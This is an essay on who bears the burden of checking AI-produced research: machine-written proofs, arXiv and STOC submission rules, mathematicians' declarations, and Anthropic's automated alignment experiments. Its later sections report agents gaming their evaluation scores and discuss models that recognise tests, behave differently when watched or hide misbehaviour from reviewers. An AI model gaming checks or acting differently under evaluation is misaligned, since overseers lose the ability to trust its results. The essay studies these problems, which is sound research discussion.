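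OpenAI's August release met few of these demands. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company published Lean code, a paper, and the model's account of how it found the proofs. He found this fairly transparent but wanted to see the prompts. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving. Outsiders can't check the model's account against the reasoning records it was based on, because OpenAI kept those records private.

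One could reply that Mossel's argument applies to claims about the models, not to the theorems. A reader can check a proof without seeing the prompts, and needs them only to test OpenAI's statement that one agent did the work alone.

Even claims about a model's ability can be refuted without inspecting its internals. A company that had exaggerated its model's ability would have done badly in First Proof's trials. Demanding all the training data also seems excessive. Hardly any leading company would agree to provide it, so the requirement would in effect ban claims about a model's ability.

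That reply is much weaker for experiments, because the prompts and failures are then part of the evidence, not just part of the result's history as they are for a proof.

### What a producer would have to supply

For a theorem, the producer should supply a complete written proof, a list of the results it depends on, and a Lean version if the producer can make one. The Lean statement and any new definitions should be in a separate file short enough for a specialist to read in an hour. The file should also list the axioms and not use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step. A named person should confirm that the statement matches the paper.

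It would be better still if someone else wrote the statement before the producer began. An agreed statement might have stopped Aletheia from solving so many problems that Erdős didn't intend. In an online Lean community discussion (2025), one user recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain for verified proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it. Another wanted Lean users to work out how to specify a target theorem so that they could check whether a person or an AI had really proved it.

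The producer should also say which of the paper's lemmas Lean has checked, and note differences such as m + 4 and m + 5. A blueprint of the proof would be a natural place for this. The student could then look up her lemma and see whether anyone still needs to check it.

For a data analysis, the producer should supply the data, the code, and a plan written before it saw any results. The plan should state which cases it will exclude, which tests it will run, and what result would count against the claim. The producer should then list every analysis it ran, including those outside the plan, and provide the agent's prompts and logs. If the data are confidential, an independent analyst could rerun the code where the data are stored. An analyst who can reproduce the numbers from the written plan, without seeing the original code, has good evidence that the paper describes what the agent did.

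A laboratory finding needs the most evidence, and the producer can't supply all of it. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that their tools don't cover claims that have to be tested in the real world, and some research questions have no clear test of success. In the earlier example of the fertiliser trial, the producer can supply the instructions for the trial, the soil measurements, the weight of grain from each plot, and a record of any plots or earlier trials that it left out. It can also send samples of the fertiliser to anyone who wants to repeat the trial. With those records, the producer has shown that yields were 8% higher in those 40 plots, but someone still has to repeat the trial on other farms to show that the fertiliser works there.

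## How journals, preprint servers and conferences divide the work

A journal that receives the fertiliser paper won't repeat the trial. Its referees will ask whether 40 plots were enough and look for gaps in the argument, but they will normally assume that the author weighed the grain and reported the weights honestly. They leave others to find out whether the fertiliser works on other farms. Since 2025, journals, preprint servers and conferences have begun to divide this work differently, mostly because AI lets authors write papers faster than referees can review them.

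### Authors, referees and readers

An author vouches for her paper when she submits it. She has to supply a complete argument and whatever data the journal asks for, and an editor who can't tell whether she is right will reject the paper. Two or three referees then look for errors, but they rarely rerun the code or work through every line of a long proof. Readers find many of the remaining errors later, often when they try to use the result and it doesn't work.

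Publication shifts the burden of proof to the critic. A reader who thinks a published theorem is false has to identify an error and convince the editor, and the theorem stands if she can't.

| Burden | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Author supplies the argument and data | Critic identifies an error |
| Persuasion | Author loses if the editor can't decide | Critic loses if the editor can't decide |
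| Verification | Author first, then referees | Whoever uses the result |

Preprint servers post papers without peer review. On arXiv, the largest of them, volunteer moderators turn away papers that fall below its standards of scholarly interest, but they don't check whether the results are true. Anyone who uses a preprint has to trust the author or check the results themselves.

In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields, but to a deadline. Submissions to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in its field, closed on 2 November, and authors will hear decisions on 1 February. Submissions must include full proofs, but the committee promises to read just the first twelve pages and reads the rest at its discretion, so STOC could accept a 60-page paper without anyone on the committee having checked page 40.

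### Who answers for the text

This division of labour works only if authors have checked their own papers, because everyone after them checks less. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work. An AI model can arguably meet the first two of these four conditions, but it can't meet the last, and the ICMJE tells journals not to list one as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, agrees and holds the human authors fully responsible for any part a machine wrote.

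Some conferences adopted this position after trying a stricter one. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned machine-generated text from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ban with a rule that lets authors use any amount of such text if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

A person can accept responsibility for a proof she doesn't understand. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she couldn't read the write-up of its proof without AI help. If she couldn't follow it unaided, an employee who signed it as author probably couldn't have either.

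A signature of that kind still has some value because it gives readers someone to contact and gives the signatory a reason to pay for a check. But she could not have found an error by reading the proof, so her name gives a referee almost no evidence that the proof is right. Authorship rules establish who should have checked the work, but not whether that person did.

Most of these rules also require authors to disclose how they used AI. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doesn't see why. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), he points out that authors are accountable anyway, that referees should look for errors in every paper, and that STOC, as he understands it, won't hold AI use against anyone. Disclosure could still help referees, because machine-written proofs in the First Proof trials were often too brief on the hardest steps. A referee who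 knows that a model wrote a proof can check those steps first. But a conference would have to tell its referees to do this, and Gasarch is right that disclosure achieves very little if nobody acts on it.

### More papers from the same people

AAAI, a large AI conference, received about 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting. Figures collected by STOC's program committee show that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. They also show that submissions to SODA and ITCS, two conferences closer to STOC's own field, grew by 50% and 66% in a year.

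If each of ICLR's 60,000 papers needs three reviews and each review takes five hours, refereeing them takes 900,000 hours, or about 450 working years. New authors can referee too, so the workload per referee rises mainly when each author submits more papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports for arXiv that open repositories are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author. If the same people write three times as many papers, each of them has to referee three times as many, or referee each one in a third of the time. Referees can use AI, but an AI reviewer's approval is still weak evidence that a paper is right.

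arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latest batch produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026) quotes a statement in which Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and use up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Papers by everyone else can wait days or weeks as a result.

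### What arXiv now asks of authors

In the autumn of 2025, arXiv stopped taking survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The Decoder reports that moderators were facing a surge of surveys that AI had probably written and that offered little original insight. arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but its moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change moves the burden of verification to journals and conferences, and authors must show that one of them has done the checking. This reduces the work for arXiv's volunteers but not the total amount of checking, and an honest survey may now reach readers months later.

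In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, an academic email address had been enough. The change moved part of the burden of vouching for newcomers from universities to individual researchers.

In May, arXiv added a one-year ban for people who submitted AI "slop" (Cole, 2026). Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the reason in a reply to complaints about penalties for invented references and similar mistakes, which Economist Writing Every Day reproduces. He said moderators were already rejecting the worst papers, but newcomers and bad actors kept trying again because a rejection had almost no consequences for them.

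arXiv's ban should work better than curl's did, because a researcher needs her own name to get credit for a paper, and a new account now needs an endorsement. It still comes late. Suppose moderators catch one careless paper in five, which is roughly the share of invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimated they stop. On average, four careless papers will get through before the moderators catch one. Their author loses a year of access, while anyone who has relied on those four papers gets nothing back and may never hear about the ban.

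The ban also covers only errors that reveal carelessness. An invented reference is good evidence that the author didn't read her own bibliography, but even a careful author could miss a false step on page 30 of a proof. Punishing people for mistakes like that would discourage honest work, so arXiv would have trouble extending the ban to the mistakes that do readers the most harm.

### The cap on submissions

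Since 1 October, each person may submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, notes that arXiv had limited people to three active submissions at a time since 2024. The monthly limit covers all subjects, and rejected papers count towards it. Boboris explains that moderators used to restrict the few people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made it hard to judge how many that is, so arXiv set a fixed limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

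The cap of two submissions a month makes authors choose between their papers before a moderator sees them. That is a small part of the verification burden, and the cap doesn't require anyone to check a paper. It also makes rejection more serious, because a rejected paper uses up half of the author's monthly limit. The cap would be impractical for a producer like OpenAI, since one person would need 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts. OpenAI put them in its own repository instead, where no cap applies.

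The first figures are not encouraging. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,152 submissions for October, a record and about 4% more than in September. One possible reason is that the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, not to its co-authors. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. There may also be too few heavy submitters to affect the total. If 500 people had each been sending ten papers a month, the cap would remove 4,000 papers, about a tenth of the flow, but if there were only 50 of them, it would remove 400, about 1%. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived in October without the cap. The delays and support tickets would be a better test than the total, because arXiv introduced the cap to save moderators' time.

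Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against limiting submissions to arXiv. If a small share of authors cause the trouble, she argues, arXiv should act against them instead of limiting everyone. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, as does a student who wants to post three thesis chapters, while a paper mill can get around the limit by rotating its submitters. She also thinks that preprint servers are meant for small and unfinished results, and that authors will stop sending them if they can lose a slot when a volunteer rejects a paper.

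Avasthi seems right about who is disadvantaged, though for most people the disadvantage is modest. The student posts her third chapter a month later, or asks a co-author to submit it if she has one. The disadvantage is more serious for somebody who uses AI well and produces four good papers a month, because their backlog grows every month.

Avasthi would instead let papers through quickly if they link their claims to data, code and a record of what the AI tools did, and hold back those that give readers no way to check their claims. This would put the burden of production on the author and would apply equally to human and machine work. She expects such records to be easy for honest researchers to produce and hard to fake in bulk. The first expectation is plausible, but the second is less certain, because a model that can invent a study can also generate data and code to go with it, and somebody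 or something has to inspect the files. Avasthi wants AI tools to do much of that inspection, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on how well those tools work.

### Five papers and a video

STOC expected a very large number of submissions for 2027 and adopted several rules as experiments after long debates in its 99-member committee. No author may appear on more than five submissions. Referees can see authors' names, which reverses a 2023 switch to anonymous review. The organisers post every submission publicly. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

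The committee says that the limit keeps the number of papers low enough for proper discussion and that named authors have to stand behind their work. It says public submission discourages rushed drafts and lets referees put a paper through a language model without breaching confidentiality. For checking, the limit reduces the committee's load, while names and public posting give authors more to lose from a bad paper and allow outsiders to find mistakes before the committee decides.

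The video requirement makes authors produce evidence that they understand their own proof, which peer review hasn't usually done. STOC treats a missing video as a withdrawal, and the speaker must be a listed author and visible on screen. Referees don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An author therefore bears the burden of persuasion both on whether her theorem deserves a place and on whether she understands it.

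Videos also bring back some of the effort that used to keep weak papers out. If a video takes a day to prepare, someone with one paper spends a day, while a group that generated 100 papers spends 100 days before any referee has spent an hour on them. The committee would spend much less time. If one member watched each video and the videos averaged 25 minutes, all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members.

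STOC's public list has more than 1,600 papers, about twice the roughly 800 that each of the two previous conferences received. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or many more without new rules. The increase doesn't prove that the rules failed, because nobody can say how many papers would have come without them, and a limit of five per author affects only the most prolific. It does suggest that most of the growth came from people who were willing to put their names to a paper and talk about it for 20 minutes. The committee also wanted better papers and talks, which nobody can judge until the conference meets in June.

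Lance Fortnow supports much of this in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), but he worries that the rules could hurt some authors. A student whose adviser already has five papers could have no room for a sixth, however good it is. Referees who have watched an author speak may mark down non-native speakers of English or be swayed by unconscious bias. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions, which could help the student. The second problem is harder to fix, because referees may reject a paper for its talk, so their bias can affect the decision. It would be safer for referees to question the author after a poor video and reject the paper only if she can't answer.

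A good talk is also weak evidence that a theorem is true. An author can understand the main idea of a proof and still miss a wrong sign on page 40, and someone who submits a correct machine-written proof with a Lean version might give a dreadful talk. STOC has a good reason to turn her away, since it wants speakers who can answer questions, but a doctoral student who only needs a reliable lemma would be better off with the Lean proof.

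FOCS, another leading conference in the same field, hasn't settled on its own rules. In *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional purposes, such as choosing the best papers and spreading results, should come first. The answer affects who should check that papers are correct. If the conference is mainly a place for people to meet, it could leave that checking to the journals.

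### New validation for old data

The publisher Frontiers now wants papers that draw on public data sets to include new validation, so that authors can't simply report a pattern they found in the data.

Suppose an agent searches a public health survey for links between 1,000 pairs of variables, of which ten are really linked. If each test detects a real link 80% of the time and wrongly reports a link in 5% of the other pairs, the agent will find eight real links and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its findings will be true. If the author then has to test every finding on separate data, about six real links and two or three false ones should survive, raising the share of true findings to about 72%. Referees could hardly have filtered out the false links by reading the original papers, because a false link looks the same on paper as a real one.

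The rule moves the burden of verification from readers to authors, who can run the second test before anyone relies on the first. It applies whether or not a machine wrote the paper, so nobody gains by hiding AI use. But public data are often the only data a poorly funded researcher has. For a rare disease there may be no second data set, and a strict editor would then reject some true findings that their authors had no way to retest.

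### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to agree on rules for the whole field. Around 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

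Under the declaration, responsibility for correctness and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". Authors should disclose their tools and help referees by providing precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Professional organisations should hold machine-assisted results to standards that fit the risks, which might mean requiring a human description of the main argument or an outside review before submission. They should also insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, since a press release can't replace review. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another.

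The blogger profbachman's post *The Leiden Declaration* describes the declaration as essentially an affirmation of long-established norms. That is fair, but the main difficulty is that those norms assumed that an author had followed her own proof and that the field had enough referees. The demand for peer-reviewed outlets would send hundreds more papers to referees who already can't keep up, and a signatory who ignores the declaration faces no penalty.

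The Leiden approach allows extra demands on machine-assisted papers. The German mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) differ on this one point, and in *AI and Mathematical Research* they call for the same requirements for correctness and verifiability whatever tool an author used. They also warn that blanket bans would lead authors to hide their use of AI. Extra demands could do the same to a lesser extent. Editors could avoid this by asking for outside review of any long proof that no human author can explain.

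### Advice to AI companies

The declaration mostly addresses mathematicians, while the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) addresses the companies. OpenAI approached some of the group's future members in September about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. AGMAI has no power over any company, and its nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid.

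AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that carry on, the advice depends on whether a mathematician fully understands the paper. If so, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody does, the company takes on several duties:

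- It searches the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and cites them.
- It has a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper.
- It deposits the paper in a repository that no AI company controls.
- It publishes the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It formalises the proof as far as possible, and states clearly what remains unformalised.
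- It reports how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.
- It helps pay for mathematicians to understand the results, through nonprofit bodies that decide how to spend the money.

This puts more of the verification burden on the producer than any of the journal or conference rules do. It also deals with the problem of nominal authorship, because a company can admit that nobody understands the proof and accept extra duties in return, instead of having to pretend that somebody does.

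OpenAI followed part of AGMAI's advice a week later. It formalised many of the main results and disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried, but it used its own repository and published few reasoning summaries. Moshkovitz also found irrelevant citations in a paper she could barely read. AGMAI wants significant results released as soon as possible and accepts an unformalised proof if formalising it would cause too much delay, so a company in a hurry can meet that point by labelling the proof as unformalised.

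The recommendations drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and had the support of what AGMAI calls a clear plurality, which may be less than half. Some mathematicians doubt that advice is worth giving. Jerome Buzzi, replying to a post by Hairer, a member of AGMAI, wrote that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that companies can ignore the group, and expects them to present its statements in whatever way suits their publicity. But nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a statement urging the companies to behave better, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to explain how.

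The same disagreement arose over a proposal similar to AGMAI's rule on prompts. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) wants anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents to describe how they did it, as experimenters describe their equipment. One reader replied that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Another said that mathematicians "simply have no leverage" over AI companies.

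The first reader is right about correctness. But Woit wants the records so that others can learn the methods and settle who had an idea first, and a Lean file doesn't help much with either. The second reader overstates the case. In August, OpenAI changed its announcement within days after mathematicians complained that it had ignored earlier work. Public criticism can evidently get a company to correct embarrassing problems that are easy to fix. Paying specialists to spend months on the remaining unformalised papers is a much larger request, and neither journals nor conferences can enforce it against a company that can publish without them.

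Universities can change what they reward, whatever the companies do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that departments rethink how they evaluate job candidates. It acknowledges that these changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads. At present, a young mathematician who spends three months checking a machine-written proof has little to show a hiring committee, even if ten other people can then use the result. If departments counted that check as research, she could do it without hurting her job prospects.

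## Automated alignment research

A mathematician can take three months to check a machine-written proof, because little depends on the theorem in the meantime. Alignment researchers may have less time, because a company about to release a model needs to know whether the model will behave as intended. AI agents now do some of the research meant to answer that question. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two experiments that tested how well agents do this work.

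### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, which dealt with the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they won't always be able to tell whether an answer is right. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The teacher makes mistakes, and the aim is for the student to do well despite them.

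The researchers scored each method on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have after training on correct answers scores 1. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct answers. If the student gets 70% right after training on the teacher's answers, it has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

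Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments and posted their results to a shared forum. Their best method scored 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

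A separate server held the correct answers and scored the predictions the agents sent it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, that the agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. An agent with unlimited tries can keep whichever version happens to do best on those particular questions, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

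The agents developed their methods on one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. When the researchers applied the best method to new tasks, it scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems but only 0.47 at judging computer code, though that was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code.

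Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they set the method up badly, and they tested only one idea. Still, the 0.97 did not carry over to the commercial model in this test.

### Ten known failures

In the August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents the more practical job of training ten familiar kinds of misbehavior out of a small model. These included deceiving people, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

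For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five public tests. A method had to improve the model's results on every test to score above zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing better on only the easiest one. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

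For comparison, 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore say the comparison isn't direct. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4.

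Programs and other copies of Claude did most of the checking. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change later. One copy of Claude read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A separate program then ran the tests. Finally, a Claude model put the trained models through invented conversations designed to bring out the bad behaviour. According to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the same Claude model also judged these conversations.

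The blog version's appendix also shows a weakness in one of the checks. The testing program was supposed to reject any method that damaged a model's general abilities, but it could miss a substantial drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial closer to AI companies' goal of having one model help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had spent those hours trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

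Agents in both experiments sometimes tried to game their scores, and the researchers threw out the attempts they caught.

In both cases, people had first built a test that measured success numerically. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research without such tests. The blog's title says that agents can "reliably" reduce alignment failures. The paper's title is fairer because it limits this claim to "well-characterized" failures.

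### How honest research could mislead

A company that is deciding whether to release a model needs more than a list of improved scores. It needs an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe given all the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that agents could help produce an assessment that looks convincing and is badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. The four researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

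1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is safe. Researchers have to judge what indirect evidence shows, and people are often bad at such judgements.
2. The errors that remain in agents' research will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.
3. The agents' findings share assumptions, so many of them can be wrong together.
4. If the assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.
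5. The agents therefore have to get these judgements right the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do so.

Measurement is difficult because researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. They can ask it questions in invented situations, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or study weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Scientists can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues mention the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, though they had no good evidence for it.

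Reviewers are likely to miss errors in AI agents' work because training that rewards convincing answers removes only the mistakes that people can see. Agents can also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could read the name and realise it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check file names. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may hurry, and in future agents may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

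This part of the argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from outside alignment research. It fits the finding by First Proof's referees that machine-written proofs were often rushed at the hardest steps. But people could still understand the methods from Anthropic's April experiment, and Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than it would have taken to come up with them.

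In most sciences, people discover a mistake when somebody builds on it and gets a strange result, as happened with Geoffrey Chang's protein structures. Those structures did no harm outside biology before the mistake was found. If an overall safety assessment of an AI model is wrong, the strange result that reveals the mistake might be the released model acting against its developer.

The lack of a safe way to learn from mistakes matters much less for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Their argument is about models capable enough to hide what they are doing, and a company can't assume that methods it has tested on weaker models will work on those. An optimistic assessment still doesn't make a disaster certain,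 since the model might be safe anyway.

They consider two ways to train agents for these judgements. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But a company can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless it can judge the harder task too. The other way is to break a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer. Some of those questions will still be hard, and somebody has to combine the answers correctly.

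### Ten papers and one assumption

To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues use the example of ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose each of ten papers reports a different test of a new model. A safe model would pass every test, and an unsafe one would have a one-in-three chance of passing each. Each pass therefore favours safety by 3 to 1. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the odds multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. A reader who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about one in 59,000.

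Now suppose all ten papers assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, an unsafe model would simply behave well during the tests and pass them all, so the papers would be worthless. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten tests is then

0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.20001.

A safe model passes in either case, so the evidence favours safety by only 1/0.20001, or about 5 to 1. The same reader should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about one in six.

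| Number of papers | Odds of safety if independent | Odds if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The odds never rise above 5 to 1, however many papers the agents write. A referee wouldn't find the problem by checking the papers one at a time, because each could report its own test correctly. If releasing an unsafe model would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold formula requires odds of at least 1,000 to 1. By treating the papers as independent, the company would release a model that it would hold back if it noticed the assumption.

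Trusting machine-written papers less than human ones doesn't help much if readers make the same allowance for error in every paper. A cautious reader who counted each of ten papers as favouring safety by only 2 to 1 would still arrive at 1,024 to 1 if she multiplied the odds together.

Investigating the assumption would be much better. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 1%, the same ten papers would favour safety by about 100 to 1. Different kinds of evidence would also help. If five papers rested on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the combined odds would be about 24 to 1.

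Agents may not produce a variety of methods unless someone makes them. In the April experiment, agents that weren't given different starting suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with users' mistaken beliefs took the same basic approach, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking shared another. A company shouldn't count 100 papers with such similar methods as 100 separate pieces of evidence, although similar methods don't necessarily share a mistake and human researchers follow fashions too.

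The shared assumption is easy to see in this example, but in practice nobody may know that such an assumption exists. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a company asked an agent to pick out a few key papers for people to examine closely, the company would have to trust the agent's choice.

### The case for relying on agents

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much alignment research is like ordinary experimental science. A biologist can use an interpretation of one experiment to predict the result of another, which someone can then run. People have a good record of judging such work, and Carlsmith expects alignment experiments to be about as easy to judge as those in biology or physics. Companies also want AI to do biology and design products, so they have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating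 its work.

Carlsmith is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He includes overall strategies in this group, and says that judging a system's safety is at least partly conceptual because it requires combining many kinds of evidence. He therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the final assessment is the hard part. They disagree more about individual findings, because Bowkis and colleagues think that even a routine experiment involves judgements that reviewers can easily get wrong, such as which behaviours to look for.

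The April experiment gives both sides some support. The researchers tested the agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant gain. Carlsmith expects errors to be discovered through tests like this. But the test worked because the researchers could score the larger model on the same kind of task. It couldn't have shown whether a good score on that task is evidence that people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

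Carlsmith also argues that if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, while the work of making them safe has to wait for "slow, scarce humans", the result looks like "a recipe for disaster". The August agents tried 1,601 methods. A specialist who spent one working day on each would need more than six years to check them, and by then the models in the experiment would be out of date. A strict rule against using unchecked findings could therefore do harm by keeping a company from using a method that would have made its next model safer.

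The harm from slow checking depends on what the company does while people check the research. If it holds back the next model until they finish, the model is delayed and safety work has time to keep up. If it goes ahead anyway, the model will be less safe than it could have been. Carlsmith supports holding back but doubts that companies and governments will do it for long.

The argument from speed is therefore a good reason to let agents use one another's unchecked findings in further research. An agent that picks its next experiment based on a false result wastes some computing time. Speed is a much weaker reason to release a model based on such findings. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which research continues while people evaluate it, and they step in only if they find a problem. This is default trust, which suits the choice of experiments but is dangerous for a release decision,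 because the errors that matter most may be the ones people don't find.

### Who should have to show that a system is safe

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, gains the most from releasing it, and can choose to wait. Other people may suffer if the model is dangerous, and most of them had no say in the decision to release it. These are good reasons to make the developer show that the model is safe instead of making critics show that it is not.

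*Taking control* (2023) argues that AI companies' own policies misplace the burden of proof. Under many of these policies, a company keeps building more powerful models until a test reveals a dangerous ability, so it continues even if the tests are inconclusive. *Taking control* would forbid development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had positive evidence of safety, which government inspectors would verify. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly distinguishes evidence of safety from a lack of clear evidence of danger. For example, a company that ran one weak test for deception and found nothing would have no evidence of danger, but hardly any evidence of safety.

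American drug law has used both approaches. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962. A company now has to show that a drug is safe and effective, and can't sell it until the FDA approves it.

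*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering a similar approval system for the most capable AI models, though it says that regulators would first have to put several other things in place. Even a regulator with all of the FDA's powers would have weaker evidence to go on than the FDA does. A drug trial measures the outcome that patients care about, starts with a small number of people, and studies a pill, which can't behave differently because it is in a trial. An AI model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test.

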